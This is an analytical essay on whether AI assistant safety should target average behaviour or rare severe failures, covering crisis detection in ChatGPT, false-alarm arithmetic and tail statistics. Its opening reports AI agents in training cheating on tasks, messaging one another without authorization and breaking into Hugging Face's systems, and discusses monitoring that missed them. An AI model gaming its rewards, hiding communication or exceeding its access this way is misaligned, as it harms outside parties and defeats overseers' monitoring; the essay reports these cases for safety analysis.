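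Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the exposed credentials. It also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, which OpenAI had not agreed to provide as of July 27 (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It said these delays were partly due to a separate finding that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Its expanded monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, and the company replied that the suit seemed to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California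 sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

People who put severe incidents first can point to the break-in as good evidence that an assistant's everyday manner can reveal little about its worst behavior. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model would compromise computer systems during exercises like these. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Someone who had studied only ordinary ChatGPT conversations would therefore have had little reason to expect the attack.

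But the attack also had causes in the model's ordinary behavior during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication had both become more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Correcting these behaviors early, across the whole model, might have prevented the attack, and Rose recommended this kind of prevention.

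There was also some warning before the incident. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the company tested the system on an incident whose details it already knew, so the system may do worse on an unfamiliar one. METR's account is also limited because its investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read the enormous transcripts.

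### Severity thresholds in frameworks and law

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but it fell far below the threshold for severe harm in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A harm reaches that threshold if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it handles many lesser harms by other means, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

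OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two levels of capability in each area. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must add sufficient safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, it needs safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI tracks an area only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability that would lead to it. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy.

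An update that added one death per million users a year could kill thousands of people within a few years. It would probably still fail the final criterion, because the deaths would come slowly and the company could withdraw the update. It might not even be reviewed, because the framework covers every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release but covers small updates only if they make a model unexpectedly more capable. A version that flattered users more but was no better at chemistry or hacking would normally be outside its scope. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of models that have had further training, though Fortune (2025) reported that he was glad overall to see the framework updated.

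In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act on their own. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk on that measure, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It planned to handle them through its Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would keep studying how its models affect emotional well-being. But a worrying result on persuasion no longer triggers the framework's conditions for release.

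The law uses lower thresholds. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. The framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Under that wording, the pharmacy failure would fall one death short. A thousand deaths after a thousand separate conversations would not count either, even if investigators could clearly trace them to the same update, unless a regulator treated the update itself as the incident.

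The EU's code counts harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so OpenAI's document lists it with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. OpenAI describes three tiers of risk for each of the others but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. That description does not fit well with an assistant that agrees slightly too readily with everyone without anyone directing it to.

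OpenAI is revising the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. When announcing the revision, the company said it wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together throughout training and release. It did not mention restoring persuasion to the list.

### Slow changes that nobody can reverse

The final criterion in OpenAI's framework would include a slow harm if nobody could remedy it. Critics of the severity-first view argue that widespread, gradual changes can be impossible to remedy. Although a company can restore an old model in an afternoon, it can't bring back the skills that people have stopped practicing or undo the ways they have reorganized institutions around AI.

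*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), an influential version of this argument, holds that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, citizens and audiences. As AI takes over more of these roles, that dependence weakens, and people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system ever revolts.

Bales describes a related danger, a polycrisis, in which several harms from AI make one another worse. He assumes that no single group dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. He argues that even then, some harms could weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality might lead to unrest. Repeated cyberattacks could exhaust governments, much as Covid left Britain's health service with little spare capacity. Rich people who could protect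 themselves would have less reason to act, and disinformation would make it harder for everyone else to agree on what to do.

One route to catastrophe he describes is competition. Companies and countries that hand decisions to AI may outperform those that don't, so any group that stops on its own falls behind. Everyone might see the problem and still be unable to go back. This is a serious objection to the claim that widespread faults are safe because people can notice and reverse them.

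Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study. He sets AI's benefits aside and gives no probability, so his argument can't supply a value of p for the break-even condition. He also acknowledges that harms can reduce one another, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. Something similar happened within OpenAI, which paused training and extended its monitoring after the break-in.

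It is also unclear how much an assistant's disposition contributes to any of this. Automation, inequality and competition between countries would continue even if every assistant behaved perfectly. Disposition more directly affects what people believe and how readily they let an assistant decide for them. A developer could make a model less flattering and more willing to encourage people to use their own judgment without much affecting the larger process.

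A little evidence suggests that users' habits can make a change harder to reverse. Protests made it harder for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o and led the company to bring it back, but that is far less serious than a change that a whole society can't undo.

If slow changes can end in permanent loss, they should also get the priority that the severity-first view gives to irreversible harm. By the figures in the table, a disposition that raised the yearly chance of a loss as bad as human extinction by one in 8 million would do as much expected harm as one that caused 1,000 deaths a year. No existing test can detect a contribution that small. Gradual disempowerment could plausibly meet OpenAI's requirements that a harm be severe, new and impossible to remedy, but it would probably fail the requirement that the company be able to measure it.

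## The case for protecting the most vulnerable users

A developer who adopts Rose's high-risk strategy looks for users in crisis and changes the assistant's replies only for them. The argument for this is that the same reply can be harmless to almost everyone and dangerous to a few. Helping a retiring teacher write a farewell letter is harmless, but giving the same help to someone who wrote an hour ago that they wanted to die could be dangerous.

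### How ChatGPT identifies and answers a crisis

A model can be trained to recognize distress in a user's messages and respond to it. A separate program, called a classifier, can also score messages as they arrive and trigger something outside the model, such as a banner with a hotline number. OpenAI uses both methods.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, which the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says was released on October 3, 2025. With help from more than 170 clinicians, the company trained the model to notice distress, calm the conversation, and direct people toward professional care. It also began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

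OpenAI added two more safeguards in May 2026. One addresses warning signs spread over several conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

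OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert for adult users. A user can nominate another adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, ideally in under an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a brief message that self-harm came up, without any of the conversation. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts.

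The October update was only partly a high-risk strategy, because everyone who used the default model got the new weights. But OpenAI aimed the training at conversations that show signs of distress, so other users should have noticed little difference.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It published these estimates with several measures of how much an update had improved the model's replies.

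| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
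| Automated test score, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the percentages to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users at the time. That gives at least 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups, with some people in more than one. If the percentages have stayed the same, 1.2 billion users would include 840,000 people in the first group and 1.8 million in each of the others. Journalists were still using the 2025 percentages in September 2026.

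These figures cover a single week. Someone who is manic in March may be well by June, while other people fall ill, so more people go through a crisis in a year than in any one week. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed list of vulnerable users.

The estimates also depend heavily on definitions. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, examined 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. According to a summary by epocrates (2026), 0.21% of them concerned mental health by one definition and 4.90% by another. OpenAI describes its own figures as initial estimates that may change materially.

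The reductions of 65% to 80% are in replies that did not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines, relative to the August 15, 2025 version of GPT-5. The announcement includes no starting rate for real conversations, so a 65% reduction could mean that failures fell from 20 in 100 replies to 7, or from 2 in 100 to 0.7.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found a smaller improvement than the automated tests showed in all three areas. For psychosis and mania, the share of replies that failed the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, whereas the clinicians found a reduction of 39%. The two numbers needn't match, because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5. Still, a developer with only the automated scores could easily have overestimated the gain.

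The clinicians also disagreed with one another. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. For about one reply in four, OpenAI had no expert consensus to train its model toward.

### What tests in 2026 found

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published an independent evaluation in August 2026. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model versions from eight developers. Automated judges then scored the replies for 14 behaviors that the researchers had defined with clinical experts.

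Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These results support OpenAI's claim that replies have improved, and other companies' models have improved too.

The remaining problems mostly arose when a user presented a crisis as a practical task. Models would still help write a story about suicide when details suggested that it was about the user. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that a model might now urge someone to seek support while supplying the harmful material in the same reply. Older models were more likely to supply it without expressing any concern.

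Transluce also found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the companies' chatbot apps than through the interfaces they sell to software developers. This suggests that most of the improvement in these simulations came from changes to the models themselves, not from safeguards added around them.

An assistant can recognize a crisis and still respond poorly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and revised a list of what a good reply to each conversation should do. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every requirement for recognizing the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step toward getting help, such as naming a suitable crisis service. In most of these conversations the model still offered some route to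 human help, but in 5.5% it offered none.

The median model met 94.5% of the requirements for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. The best model met 74.6% of the calming requirements, so other developers could presumably do better. A test that checked only whether models refused dangerous requests would have missed most of this difference.

OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries also found that the rate of safe responses in difficult cases involving suicide or self-harm rose by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. For threats to other people, the rate rose by 16% and 52%, respectively.

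All of these studies measured replies, and none tracked what happened to users afterward. Even if a model always gives the right hotline number, users may not call it. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers that catalogued 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots. The reviewers concluded that it remained unclear how often sycophancy and several other faults occur and how they affect users.

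No one knows whether the new safeguards have prevented any deaths or hospital admissions. Few people would accept an experiment that withheld help from a random half of suicidal users. But a developer could randomly give users one of two reasonable responses, such as a hotline number or an offer to help write to a friend, and count how many people in each group contacted someone.

### Help for people who have told nobody

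People in distress seem to use assistants more than others. In a survey by Ueda (2026), respondents with suicidal thoughts had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy AI users, after adjustment for other differences. Whether the suicidal thoughts or the heavy use came first, the people in most danger receive a disproportionate number of the replies, so improving those replies could do a lot of good.

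A user's danger may also be visible only in their conversations with an assistant. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a 2026 survey of adolescents and young adults in the United States, found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. She had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Making ChatGPT slightly less agreeable for everyone would not have alerted any of them.

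Targeted protections also place little burden on other users. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries in everyday chats, people showed no meaningful preference between replies written with them and without them. An assistant that treated every sad remark as an emergency would irritate hundreds of millions of people, and some would learn to ignore its warnings. OpenAI ran this test itself, though, and comparing replies can't capture harms that users don't see, such as a loss of privacy.

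### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector looks for the 0.07% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of other users whom it correctly leaves alone, is 99%. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
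| Not flagged | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flags are correct, or about 6%, and the detector misses one case in ten. Most flags are wrong because the 1% error rate applies to users who are not in crisis, a group more than 1,400 times as large as the group in crisis. Across 1.2 billion users, the detector would raise about 12 million false alarms a week and miss 84,000 people in crisis.

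In a footnote to its 2025 announcement, OpenAI compares its detection systems to tests for rare diseases and acknowledges that catching a useful share of dangerous conversations means accepting some false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* attributes past failures to block harmful content mainly to a classifier that underestimated severity. The company responded by adjusting the thresholds.

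The same arithmetic makes prevalence hard to measure. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would indicate a prevalence of 0.07% even if nobody were ill.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Of the 10,623 flagged users, it would confirm 567 who were in crisis and about 100 who weren't, so 85% of the confirmed flags would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 133 of the 700 people in crisis, or 19%. Real checks would probably do worse because an ambiguous message can mislead both.

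People could do the second check, but not for every flag. At five minutes per review, checking each week's flags from 1.2 billion users would take about 26,500 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact reviewers as a small team. They can manage because they see only serious cases among users who have enrolled.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the assistant does in response. Sixteen false alarms for each person in crisis may be acceptable if the assistant only asks users whether they are all right, but would be intolerable if it messages a user's sister. A developer can therefore set a low threshold for gentle responses and a much higher one for intrusive responses. This works only if the gentle responses are mild. A novelist whose assistant keeps refusing to write a death scene is badly served, and so is someone who wanted to talk about grief and got a list of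 phone numbers.

### Predicting harm and noticing distress

Detectors are much worse at predicting who will later come to harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* combined 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or self-harm leading to hospital treatment. The algorithms had a sensitivity of 45% to 82% and a specificity of 91% to 95%. In populations where these events are rare, only about one in a thousand people flagged would go on to have one.

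The detector in the worked example flagged people in crisis at 90 times the rate of other users, whereas the programs in the review flagged them at between 6.5 and 9.9 times the rate. At a prevalence of 0.07%, only about 0.7% of flags would be correct even for the best of those programs.

A supporter of targeting can reply that an assistant has an easier task because it needs to notice what someone is expressing now. A person who writes that they want to die deserves a careful answer whatever they would have done next. This argument is good for explicit statements but weaker for people who hide their distress in a story or never mention it. In *DistressBench*, the median model met 82.5% of the requirements for recognizing a crisis, but the weakest met only 20.2%.

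Developers can also protect a whole group, such as teenagers, without working out which members are in danger. To do so, they have to identify the group correctly and give it a version that is actually safer. After extensive testing, the child safety organization Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

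### Privacy and reach

Software has to examine the messages of all million users to find 700 of them. Some users confide in an assistant because they think nobody else will find out, and they may stop if they expect an alert. Notes that carry over between conversations also create a risk, because a mistaken note could affect replies to a user who is well. In OpenAI's tests, the safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

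OpenAI responds by limiting what it keeps and shares. Trusted Contact sends no transcripts, and users can remove the contact at any time. But because users must opt in, the safeguard may not reach those who need it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about the feature. A colleague who opened a new account saw none either. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no numbers.

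Experts NPR consulted had mixed views. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside had held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, and they wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to name a contact, and detection by an assistant would matter most for them. Offering the feature to every new user, well before any crisis, would reach more of them without forcing it on anyone.

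### A cause that stays in place

Rose objected to the high-risk strategy mainly because it leaves the causes of a problem in place. If an assistant's readiness to agree helps turn a user's odd suspicion into a fixed delusion over several weeks, a safeguard that begins when the user shows signs of psychosis comes late. It also leaves the assistant just as agreeable to the next person with an odd suspicion. Emotional reliance raises this problem most directly, because ChatGPT is necessarily part of the cause of any attachment to it. Its ordinary warmth may have encouraged some of the attachment that OpenAI now tries to detect.

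Many crises start with illness, bereavement or debt, and no change to an assistant's manner would prevent them. Someone who is suicidal needs a good answer immediately. Improving how a model handles crises can also improve its general disposition. OpenAI's guidelines now tell its models to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, and a model that learns this may become less likely to endorse other false beliefs. Developers would have to measure how far such training carries over.

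Targeting helps least when a person's trouble doesn't look like an emergency. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations of AI in mental health have concentrated on emergencies, which leaves developers knowing less about other conversations. A man who asks whether to put his savings into a friend's failing restaurant may be about to make a disastrous decision, but nothing he writes would set off a detector for psychosis, suicide or emotional reliance.

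## How far the tail moves when the average moves

Making an assistant slightly less agreeable might help someone about to put their savings into a failing restaurant. It might also reduce the number of people whose delusions the assistant confirms, but only if its worst replies become rarer as its ordinary ones improve. People who want to change the average expect this, while people who put severe failures first doubt it. Part of the disagreement is mathematical, and we can settle that part by assuming a shape for the distribution of replies and calculating how a shift in the average changes the tail.

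### A shift in a normal distribution

Suppose reviewers score an assistant's replies for sycophancy and the scores follow a normal distribution. Let Q(z) be the share of replies that score more than z standard deviations above the mean. Q(2) is about 2.3%, Q(3) about 0.13% and Q(4) about 0.003%.

An update then raises every score by d standard deviations. The threshold for a dangerous reply doesn't move, so it now lies only z − d standard deviations above the new mean, and the share of replies beyond it is Q(z − d). The tail ratio is the new share divided by the old one:

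tail ratio = Q(z − d) / Q(z).

An update can also make replies more varied without changing their average. If the standard deviation grows by 10%, a threshold that was z standard deviations above the mean is now only z / 1.1 standard deviations above it, and the ratio becomes Q(z / 1.1) / Q(z). The last column below combines a 0.2 SD improvement in the average with a 10% wider spread.

| Threshold | Mean 0.1 SD higher | Mean 0.2 SD higher | Mean 0.5 SD higher | Same mean, 10% wider | Mean 0.2 SD lower, 10% wider |
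|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.94 | 1.14 | 0.87 |
| 2 SD | 1.26 | 1.58 | 2.94 | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| 3 SD | 1.38 | 1.89 | 4.60 | 2.37 | 1.34 |
| 4 SD | 1.52 | 2.28 | 7.35 | 4.37 | 2.12 |

The ratio for a given shift grows with the threshold because the bell curve falls by a larger factor with each further step from the mean. Its height at x standard deviations (SD) from the mean is proportional to e^(−x²/2), where e is about 2.718. Raising the mean by d SD multiplies the height at x by e^(xd − d²/2). A shift of 0.2 SD therefore makes the curve 1.46 times as high at 2 SD above the original mean and 2.18 times as high at 4 SD.

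The tail's sensitivity to the mean is the best mathematical support for Rose's view. Raising the mean by 0.2 SD would be hard to notice in any single conversation, yet it would more than double the number of replies beyond four standard deviations. Lowering it by the same amount would remove 39% of the replies beyond two standard deviations and 58% of those beyond four.

In absolute terms, though, the upward shift would push about 13,000 more of every million replies beyond two standard deviations, but only 41 more beyond four. For the two increases to do equal harm, each of those 41 replies would have to do over 300 times as much harm as each of the 13,000.

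Beyond 2.2 standard deviations, a 10% wider spread adds more replies than a 0.2 SD shift in the average does. An update that matched the model's tone more closely to each user could widen the spread by making replies firmer for people who like an argument and softer for people who want agreement. Testers who reported only the average would see no change. In the last column, the average would improve while the number of replies beyond four standard deviations doubled.

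### Tails of other shapes

Real scores are rarely exactly normal, and a developer with a few thousand scored replies has almost no data four or more standard deviations from the mean. Two other distribution shapes are common enough to consider.

In an exponential tail, moving the threshold out by a fixed distance always cuts the share of replies beyond it by the same proportion. If the share beyond x is proportional to exp(−x), with x in standard deviations, a shift of d multiplies that share by exp(d) at every threshold. A shift of 0.2 SD therefore multiplies it by 1.22.

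In a power-law tail, the share beyond x is proportional to 1/x^p. A shift of d multiplies that share by (x / (x − d))^p, which gets closer to 1 as x grows. The table uses p = 3.

| Threshold | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| 3 SD | 1.89 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 4 SD | 2.28 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| 10 SD | 7.4 | 1.22 | 1.06 |

So the same shift can multiply the number of the most extreme cases by seven or leave it almost unchanged. If severe incidents have the heavy tail suspected by people who prioritize them, adding a little to every incident hardly changes the largest ones. Scaling every incident has more effect. In the invented example where death tolls follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.1, making every incident 10% larger would raise the share above any threshold by 11%.

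A tail can also contain failures with a separate cause. Suppose that in every million replies, 32 are dangerous because the model is too agreeable and another 100 because of an unrelated software fault. A 0.2 SD increase in average agreeableness raises the total from 132 to 173. That is an increase of 31%, much less than the 128% that the normal distribution implies for the failures caused by agreeableness. Making the model less agreeable could prevent at most 32 of the original 132.

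A developer can check the tail's shape by plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the share of replies beyond each threshold. The line bends downward for a normal distribution and is straight for an exponential one. For a power law, it is straight only when the thresholds are also on a logarithmic scale. Extending any of these lines past the data is risky, which limits how well small tests can forecast rare behavior.

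### When protecting a few people prevents more

In the threshold model, a reply is either dangerous or not. A user's risk usually rises more gradually, and whether a population strategy prevents more harm than a high-risk strategy depends on how steeply that risk rises.

Let x be a user's vulnerability, in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that x is normally distributed and that the user's risk of harm is proportional to exp(bx), where b sets how steeply risk rises with vulnerability. Each additional standard deviation multiplies the risk by 2.7 if b = 1 and by 7.4 if b = 2.

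If a developer lowers everyone's x by d, every user's risk is multiplied by exp(−bd), so the shift prevents a fraction 1 − exp(−bd) of cases.

The distribution of cases is proportional to the bell curve of users, exp(−x²/2), multiplied by the risk, exp(bx). This product is proportional to exp(−(x − b)²/2), which is the same bell curve centered on b instead of zero. The share of harmed people who were more than z standard deviations above the average user is therefore Q(z − b). The next table compares fully protecting the top 2.3% of users, those more than two standard deviations above the average, with shifting everyone by 0.2 SD.

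| b | Risk multiplied per SD | Cases among the top 2.3% | Cases prevented by a 0.2 SD shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 16% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 31% | 26% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 50% | 33% |

When b = 1, the shift prevents slightly more cases than completely protecting the top 2.3% would. When b = 2, the top 2.3% produce half of all cases, so completely protecting them prevents far more than the shift does. The two prevent the same number of cases when b is about 1.2, which means each standard deviation multiplies the risk by about 3.3.

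For some diseases, most cases clearly come from people outside the high-risk group. In the British heart disease project that Rose described, the 2% of men who appeared to be at highest risk had 12% of the heart attacks, which corresponds to a b of about 0.9. Dementia looks similar. *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?* cites an analysis of four risk scores with cut-offs chosen to limit false alarms. In that analysis, 84% to 91% of later cases came from people the scores had rated as normal risk. By contrast, *Distribution of Major Health Risks* suggests that binge drinking by young men may explain much of their large share of road injuries, so measures aimed at their drinking might work better than a higher alcohol tax for everyone.

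Full protection is a generous assumption. *The High-benefit Approach* warns that the people at highest risk are not always the ones who benefit from treatment. At b = 2, a safeguard that prevented half of the harm in the top group would prevent 25% of all cases, fewer than the shift would. It would have to prevent about two thirds of the group's harm to match the shift.

Developers also can't observe x directly. They have a detector's score, which may only roughly follow a user's real risk. If the correlation between the two is r, the users with the top 2.3% of scores produce Q(2 − rb) of the cases. With b = 2 and a correlation of 0.7, that is 27%, and the shift wins again even if protection is complete. Putting the pieces together, targeting prevents more than a shift when

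e × Q(z − rb) > 1 − exp(−bd),

where e is the share of harm that the safeguard prevents among the users it reaches.

These corrections all favor the population strategy, but an equally important one favors targeting. The d in the formula is a shift in users' risk, and a change of 0.2 SD in a model's replies may move users' risk by much less. If the change moves their risk by 0.01 SD and b is 1, it prevents 1% of cases. A safeguard that is 10% effective among the 2.3% of users at highest risk prevents 1.6%. Nobody has published a value of b or d for the users of any assistant.

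### Evidence from whole populations

Rose's supporters can cite data as well as algebra. In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, Rose and Day (1990) used measurements from Intersalt, an international study of blood pressure that sampled adults in 52 populations across 32 countries. For each population, they compared the average on four measures with the share of people above a fixed threshold, whom they called "deviant" in the statistical sense.

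Across populations, the correlation between average alcohol intake and the proportion of heavy drinkers was 0.97, with heavy drinking defined as more than 300 ml of pure alcohol a week, about the amount in three bottles of wine. The equivalent correlation was 0.94 for obesity, 0.85 for high blood pressure and 0.78 for very high sodium intake. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so the average accounted for 94% of the differences between populations in heavy drinking but only 61% of those in very high sodium intake. *Public mental health from an international perspective* adds that a weekly average 15 ml of alcohol lower, about a small glass of wine, was associated with considerably less problem drinking.

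Rose and Day concluded that such distributions "move up and down as a whole". If they are right, a society can't have many moderate drinkers without having some heavy ones, and the moderate majority shares responsibility for them.

One difficulty is that heavy drinkers themselves raise the average. Imagine two countries where 95% of people drink 100 ml a week. The remaining 5% also drink 100 ml in the first country, but drink 700 ml in the second. The averages are 100 ml and 130 ml, and the second country has all the heavy drinkers, although ordinary people drink the same amount in both. Rose and Day knew about this problem and also compared the number of extreme cases with the average of everyone else. In this example, that average is 100 ml in both countries, so the apparent link disappears.

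Others thought the correlation was real but unimportant. Petr Skrabanek, a Dublin academic, wrote in *The Death of Humane Medicine and the Rise of Coercive Healthism* (1994) that linking the number of alcoholics to average consumption was about as useful as proving that "grass grows greener in wet climates". He complained that governments had seized on the correlation as a reason to raise taxes on everybody. He also thought that treating alcohol as the cause of alcoholism missed the real question of why some people drink more than is good for them.

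That is a fair question about individuals, but rain does make grass greener, so Skrabanek's comparison partly supports Rose's point. A comparison between countries can't show why heavy and moderate drinkers' consumption varies together. Heavy drinkers may copy their friends, or both groups may drink more where alcohol is cheap. This distinction matters less for prevention, because a government that raises the price can affect both groups either way. Similarly, a training change that reduces both mild and severe flattery would help a developer even if the mild kind doesn't cause the severe kind.

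### Where the average predicts poorly

Rose and Day studied excesses of weight, blood pressure, salt and alcohol. In *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys*, Razak, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) asked whether the same link holds for deficiencies. They analyzed the body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height, of 524,380 women aged 20 to 49 in 65 low- and middle-income countries. For 44 of the countries, they also had hemoglobin measurements, which show who is anemic.

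| Condition | Correlation of its prevalence with the population mean |
|---|---|
| Overweight (BMI above 25) | 0.99 |
| Obesity (BMI above 30) | 0.97 |
| Underweight (BMI below 18.5) | −0.82 |
| Anemia | −0.68 |
| Severe undernutrition (BMI below 16) | −0.61 |
| Severe anemia | −0.55 |

The minus signs are expected, since a higher average should mean fewer people with too little. But the links are weaker, especially for the most serious conditions. Where average BMI was one unit higher, obesity was 4.2 percentage points more common, while severe undernutrition was only 0.32 points less common. Average BMI accounted for 93% of the variation between countries in obesity and 38% of the variation in severe undernutrition (the squared correlations).

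Common conditions affect an average more than rare ones do, which may explain part of the gap. But Razak and colleagues found a weaker link for scarcity even when they compared conditions of similar prevalence. They also repeated Rose and Day's check, leaving the cases out of the average. All the correlations weakened, and those for scarcity remained the weakest.

Part of the explanation is that BMI becomes more spread out as the average rises. Earlier research that Razak and colleagues cite found that the standard deviation grew by about 0.3 units for each unit of increase in the average. Suppose the average is 23 and the standard deviation is 4, so that the limits for obesity and severe undernutrition are equally far from the average, and 4.0% of women lie beyond each. If the average rises to 24 and the standard deviation stays the same, obesity rises to 6.7% and severe undernutrition falls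 to 2.3%. If the standard deviation also rises to 4.3, obesity rises to 8.1% and severe undernutrition falls only about half as much, to 3.1%.

The causes differ too. The poorest women may lack enough food while the rest of the country grows richer and heavier. In 60% of the countries, severe undernutrition had not declined in over a decade of follow-up. Razak and colleagues point out that a campaign to reduce average weight could increase the number of underweight people, a serious danger in India, where underweight was ten times as common as obesity.

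Their data cover only women, and again compare countries at one time rather than tracking the effect of a deliberate change. Even so, they give a reason to doubt that a whole distribution shifts by the same amount whenever its average changes. For an assistant, "too little" could mean too little agreement with users who are right. A developer who lowers average agreeableness would also need to count replies with this problem, and couldn't infer their number from the average.

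### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

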